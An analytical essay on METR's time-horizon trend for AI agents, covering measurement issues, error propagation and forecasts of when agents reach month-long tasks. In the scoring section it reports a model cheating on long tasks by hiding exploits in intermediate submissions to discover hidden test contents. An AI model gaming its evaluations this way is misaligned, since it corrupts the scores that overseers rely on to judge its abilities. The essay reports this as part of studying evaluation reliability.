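A new suite may contain too many precisely specified projects, because they are the easiest long tasks to score automatically. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon on the old kind of task, with a slope parameter of 0.84. It should then solve 89% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 100-hour ones. If the new 100-hour tasks are so clearly specified that they are no harder than 25-hour tasks of the old kind, the model should solve 35% of them instead. A logistic curve through 89% at one hour and 35% at 100 hours reaches 50% at about 35 hours, so the measured horizon nearly triples even though the model hasn't changed.

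Open-ended tasks would have the opposite effect, and METR added some of those too, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. How much the new suite differs from the old one depends on which kind of task has more weight in the fit.

An analyst can't detect such a mismatch from a single doubling time and has to look at the success rates themselves, for instance by checking whether models do as well on new tasks of 10 to 30 hours as on old tasks of that length. If the success rate levels off or rises where the new tasks begin, the two sets are on different scales. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots of this kind, especially as suites add longer tasks. The November report has an appendix on diagnostics.

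#### Costlier and cheaper tasks

Kinniment and colleagues split the tasks by cost. AI agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, but their time horizons doubled at a similar pace in both groups.

If cost changes horizons by a constant factor, the mix of cheap and costly tasks affects the height of the trend line but not its slope, provided the mix is the same at every task length. Suppose instead that nearly all the long tasks are costly and the short ones are cheap, and that the horizon on costly tasks is two-thirds of that on cheap ones. The newest models' horizons would then be too low relative to the older models', and a true doubling time of 3.3 months would appear as 3.6 months over a 20-month trend.

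The agreement between the two groups is also hard to interpret because the overall estimate is so uncertain. If each group contained half of the information, its interval would be about 40% wider on a logarithmic scale, from roughly 1.7 to 5.6 months. The groups could then easily appear to agree even if their true doubling times were three and five months.

### Longer runs and scoring

METR normally makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs on TH1.1, and limits the time and tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt. The runs should take a day, but restarts, repairs and checks usually extend the process to one or two weeks. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a separate small set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures.

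The limits and the set-up matter more for a task that would take a person 200 hours. A model may run out of tokens on a task it could otherwise complete, and its score would then reflect the token budget more than its ability, so METR checks whether the budget was large enough.

Long tasks also give models more opportunities to cheat, which METR (2026) defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. Depending on how METR scored such attempts, the model's horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours. The rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts in the scaffold, so two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rules might still get different horizons.

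Even with harder tasks, human reviewers' decisions about a handful of suspicious runs can change the ranking of the strongest models if only a few tasks can distinguish them.

### Is a 200-hour task still one task?

METR requires a task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. Cotra argues that this requirement becomes hard to meet as tasks get longer. An hour of debugging is very hard to split usefully between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game that takes a day is only slightly easier to divide. But in a month of work on an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock, and the team will finish sooner than one person would.

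If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, length stops being a good measure of difficulty. A 200-hour project might have ten 20-hour stages, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each stage 90% of the time finishes the whole project only 35% of the time. If it can tell when a stage has failed and retry it once with the same chance of success, it completes each stage 99% of the time and the project 90% of the time. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because repeated attempts at METR's tasks usually end the same way.

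For such a project, a small gain in reliability, or a better way of noticing mistakes, could raise the horizon from tens of hours to hundreds. The measured doubling time would then become very short, even though agents had not become comparably better at any one stage. Cotra suggests that in the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the work of others.

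She thinks this probably won't work completely. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole project, and written plans capture only part of that understanding. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, and could keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

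One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two measures are close for a one-hour task but diverge for longer ones. If team time grew half as fast as individual time on a logarithmic scale above 30 hours, the step from 30 to 200 individual hours would count as 1.4 doublings instead of 2.7. The best models' horizons would then take twice as long to double over that range, even with the same models and results.

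### Work that a program cannot score

The 3.6-month figure mainly describes tasks whose results can be checked. METR also tested AI models on work that calls for judgement, where they were weaker. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

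Models have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. But a few such grades can't be converted into hours of human work, so they don't yield a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI reported a similar gap in the same week. Its models did less well on real work assigned by its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about whether the gap will last. It could persist as models improve, because reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, or judgement could follow the same trend some years behind.

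## Forecasts of month-long tasks, checked against results up to December 2026

An extrapolation to month-long tasks starts from a horizon h, applies a doubling time T and assumes that T will stay the same. The wait is then

wait = T × log₂(167 hours / h)

When METR published its first trend in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about one hour, so a month-long horizon was 7.4 doublings away. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as saying that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, about 2.1 doublings remained by November 2026.

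The table gives the wait from both starting points. The first three doubling times are METR's November estimate of 3.6 months and the ends of its interval, and the fourth is the long-run doubling time.

| Doubling time | From 1 hour, March 2025 | From 40 hours, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 15.5 months (July 2026) | 4.3 months (March 2027) |
| 3.6 months | 26.6 months (June 2027) | 7.4 months (July 2027) |
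| 4.9 months | 36.2 months (March 2028) | 10.1 months (September 2027) |
| 7 months | 51.7 months (July 2029) | 14.4 months (February 2028) |

The choice of rate now moves the date by ten months, compared with three years in March 2025. The two dates in the 3.6-month row nearly agree because the horizon has grown at close to that pace in between, doubling 5.3 times in 20 months, or once every 3.8 months.

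The dates in the last column may be slightly late. Researchers were already testing GPT-6 Astra in September, and METR's trend lines use release dates. Counting from September would make each date about two months earlier.

### Errors in the starting horizon

A twofold error in the starting horizon always moves the date by one doubling time. That was a small part of the wait when 7.4 doublings remained, but it is about half of the wait now. If the errors in the starting horizon and the doubling time are independent, they combine roughly as

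(error in date)² = (T × error in log₂ h)² + (log₂(167/h) × error in T)²

For illustration, the next table uses a doubling time of 3.6 ± 1.4 months and a starting horizon that could be wrong by a factor of two.

| | From 1 hour | From 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Error due to the starting horizon | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Error due to the doubling time | 10.3 months | 2.9 months |
| Combined error | 10.9 months | 4.6 months |
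| Starting horizon's share of the squared error | 11% | 61% |

A factor of two is not an extreme assumption, since the systematic error in task lengths that ErnestScribbler considered shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold shift moves the forecast date for month-long tasks to February 2027 or November 2027, depending on the direction of the error.

The errors are also not really independent, because overestimating the newest horizons makes the trend too steep as well. The next table shows the doubling time calculated from the two points, assuming that the one-hour horizon of March 2025 was correct.

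| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time since March 2025 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4.6 months | January 2028 |
| 40 hours | 3.8 months | July 2027 |
| 80 hours | 3.2 months | March 2027 |

Halving the latest horizon delays the date by more than six months, although one doubling takes less than four.

#### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 was then 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Counting from the model's release in early February 2026 gives these dates:

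| Starting horizon | Month-long tasks at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | November 2027 |
| 12 hours | June 2027 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 |

The first and last dates are 16 months apart, even though the rate is the same. Pairing the lowest horizon with the slowest rate and the highest with the fastest stretches the gap to almost 22 months, from June 2026 to April 2028. (Such a pairing is less likely than either extreme alone.)

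Forecasters can reduce this uncertainty by starting from a trend line through many models instead of from the newest model's horizon. This helps only in part, because all the models take the same tasks. If n models' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 11 independent models, the factor would be 0.30, a 70% reduction. But Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models. At that correlation, the factor is 0.66, and it can't fall below 0.62 however many models METR tests. For Opus 4.6, this would narrow the 16-month gap to about ten months.

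These figures are only a guide, because a trend line isn't a simple average. The correlation may be higher among the newest models, whose horizons all depend on the same few long tasks.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The March 2025 forecast was too slow. The next table starts from a one-hour horizon and applies the rates that Kwa and colleagues considered in 2025.

| Assumed doubling time | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
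|---|---|
| 207 days, the main estimate | 7.7 hours |
| 166 to 240 days, its interval | 12.8 to 5.8 hours |
| 143 days, from 2024 models | 19 hours |
| 3 months, the fast end of METR's informal range | 102 hours |

The reported horizon of about 40 hours is five times what the main estimate implies. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 raises the prediction to 13 hours, which is still far too low. The uncertain lengths of METR's newest tasks probably can't explain the whole difference, because even a true horizon of 20 hours would be well above the interval.

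The central forecast of mid-2029 for month-long tasks could still be right, but only if growth slows sharply. If the time horizon took until then to grow from 40 to 167 hours, it would be doubling once every 15 months. The best models last improved that slowly between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers' wider expectations have held up better. In a comment on METR's announcement, a member of Kwa and colleagues' team wrote that their uncertainty ran roughly from 2027, the date implied by the recent trend, to 2029–2030, the date implied by the long-run trend. METR's current rate puts month-long tasks near the early end of that range. So far, the faster recent trend, which the team trusted less, has predicted progress better than the long-run trend.

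#### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the best models at the end of the year was 24 hours. She reasoned that the 2019–2025 trend, a little less than two doublings a year, would bring them to just under 20 hours, and she raised her median because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

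By March, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative". She found it hard to believe that after ten more months of progress at the recent pace, AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could measure one that long.

| Forecast by Cotra | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
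|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8 months |
| January, median | 24 hours | 6 months |
| January, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4 months |
| March | over 100 hours | under 4 months |

(The doubling times count from Opus 4.5 for the January forecasts and from Opus 4.6 for the March one.)

METR's November result is much higher than the January median, about equal to the 80th percentile, and less than half of the March guess. At 3.6 months per doubling, a time horizon of 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 52 hours by the end of December.

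The March guess may have been too high because of its starting point rather than its rate. Growth from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's later estimate. But METR's correction for errors in task length would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.6 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to 74 hours by late November, and a 7.6-hour horizon would grow to 47 hours, close to the reported figure.

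#### METR's projection for July 2027

A naive extrapolation by Kinniment and colleagues reaches 200-hour horizons in July 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026 gives almost the same answer, the end of July. Using the ends of the interval for the doubling time gives dates from mid-April to the end of October 2027, before allowing for error in the starting horizon.

The projection only extends the trend, so it is not separate evidence that the trend will last. METR would also have trouble confirming it, because its longest tasks take about 200 hours. The trend mainly describes work that a program can check.

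The last point could matter far more than a few months' error in the rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates the best models' 80% horizon for 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

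The converted figure of 26.7 hours seems too high. With METR's shared slope, a model's 50% horizon is about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of 139 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only 7.7 hours. That is still 38 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a gap of 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at METR's rate. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, horizons on real work not only start lower but also grow more slowly.

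Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign are impossible. Depending on how many are, this could explain a little of the gap or nearly all of it. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model has to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope parameter of 0.84, that shortens its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3. If 19% are impossible, it has to solve almost 99% of the others, and the factor is 35. Nobody can reliably estimate the delay from the internal horizons without knowing what share of the tasks is impossible.

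### Why the pace could slow

The doubling time could lengthen if training compute grows more slowly or if expanding reinforcement learning stops producing quick gains. Kwa and colleagues expected better algorithms to partly offset slower compute growth, however.

A temporary burst of spending can also look like a lasting change in the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and that its jump in ability might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not sustain. If one of the 5.3 doublings since March 2025 was a one-off, the underlying doubling time is 4.6 months instead of 3.8, and the time needed to go from a 40-hour horizon to a month-long one grows from about eight months to nine and a half.

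The remaining tasks might also be harder than their length suggests, which Nguyen and Fithian leave open for tasks longer than 30 hours. If each of the last two doublings took twice as much progress as earlier ones, the wait would be about 15 months, roughly the same as if the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months.

### Why the pace could increase

AI systems may already be speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the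 increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double if software used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds.

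Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the required boost may now be around tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

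The model allows for acceleration but does not guarantee it. Better AI adds labour, which produces better AI. But ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a compute shortage rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that shortages could still appear later. He also notes that some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made progress easier, rather than from more research effort.

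METR's horizons do not yet show a comparable speed-up. The horizon doubled every 3.4 months from March 2025, when it was one hour, to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours. It then doubled every 4.1 months to reach 40 hours, or every 3.3 months if the 40-hour horizon dates from September 2026. Each rate depends on only two horizons, but neither later rate is close to twice the earlier one.

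The choice of models may explain the difference. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, and the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's chart covers public models, so a developer could have a model with a month-long horizon well before one appears on the chart.

If the pace of public models doubled from here, the doubling time would fall to 1.8 months and the wait would be less than four months, ending in March 2027. But the 3.6-month trend includes models from the past year, so it already captures part of any speed-up in their development. Applying Anthropic's whole twofold increase to that trend would count some of the acceleration twice.

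### What the intervals cannot include

The future horizon depends on growth that has not happened yet. If b(s) is the number of doublings per month at time s, then

log₂ h(future) = log₂ h(now) + ∫ b(s) ds

where the integral runs from now to the forecast date. METR's bootstrap shows how well the data determine the present horizon and the average of b in the past. Every redraw then extends the same kind of straight line. None of them contains a shortage of compute in 2027 or a research team with ten times its present output, because the past data contain neither. More tasks would narrow the interval without making it any more likely to cover such a change.

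Fitting a more flexible curve does not avoid the problem. The data can't determine the ceiling of an S-shaped curve, as METR notes, and accelerating curves are just as hard to estimate. In the same comment on METR's announcement, the member of Kwa and colleagues' team said the paper left out an accelerating forecast because the result would depend heavily on whether each doubling sped up growth by 10% or 20%, and the data could not show which.

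The next table shows how much this assumption matters, starting with a seven-month doubling in March 2025 and a 3.6-month doubling in November 2026.

| Each doubling compared with the last | From 1 hour, March 2025 | From 40 hours, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer | 99 months | 8.2 months |
| Same length | 52 months | 7.4 months |
| 10% shorter | 38 months | 7.0 months |
| 20% shorter | 28 months | 6.6 months |

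With only two doublings left, a gradual change in the doubling time moves the forecast date by less than a month, though the same change could have moved it by years in 2025. Only an abrupt change would now make a large difference. An immediate return to seven-month doublings would add seven months, about as much as finding that today's true horizon is 10 hours instead of 40.
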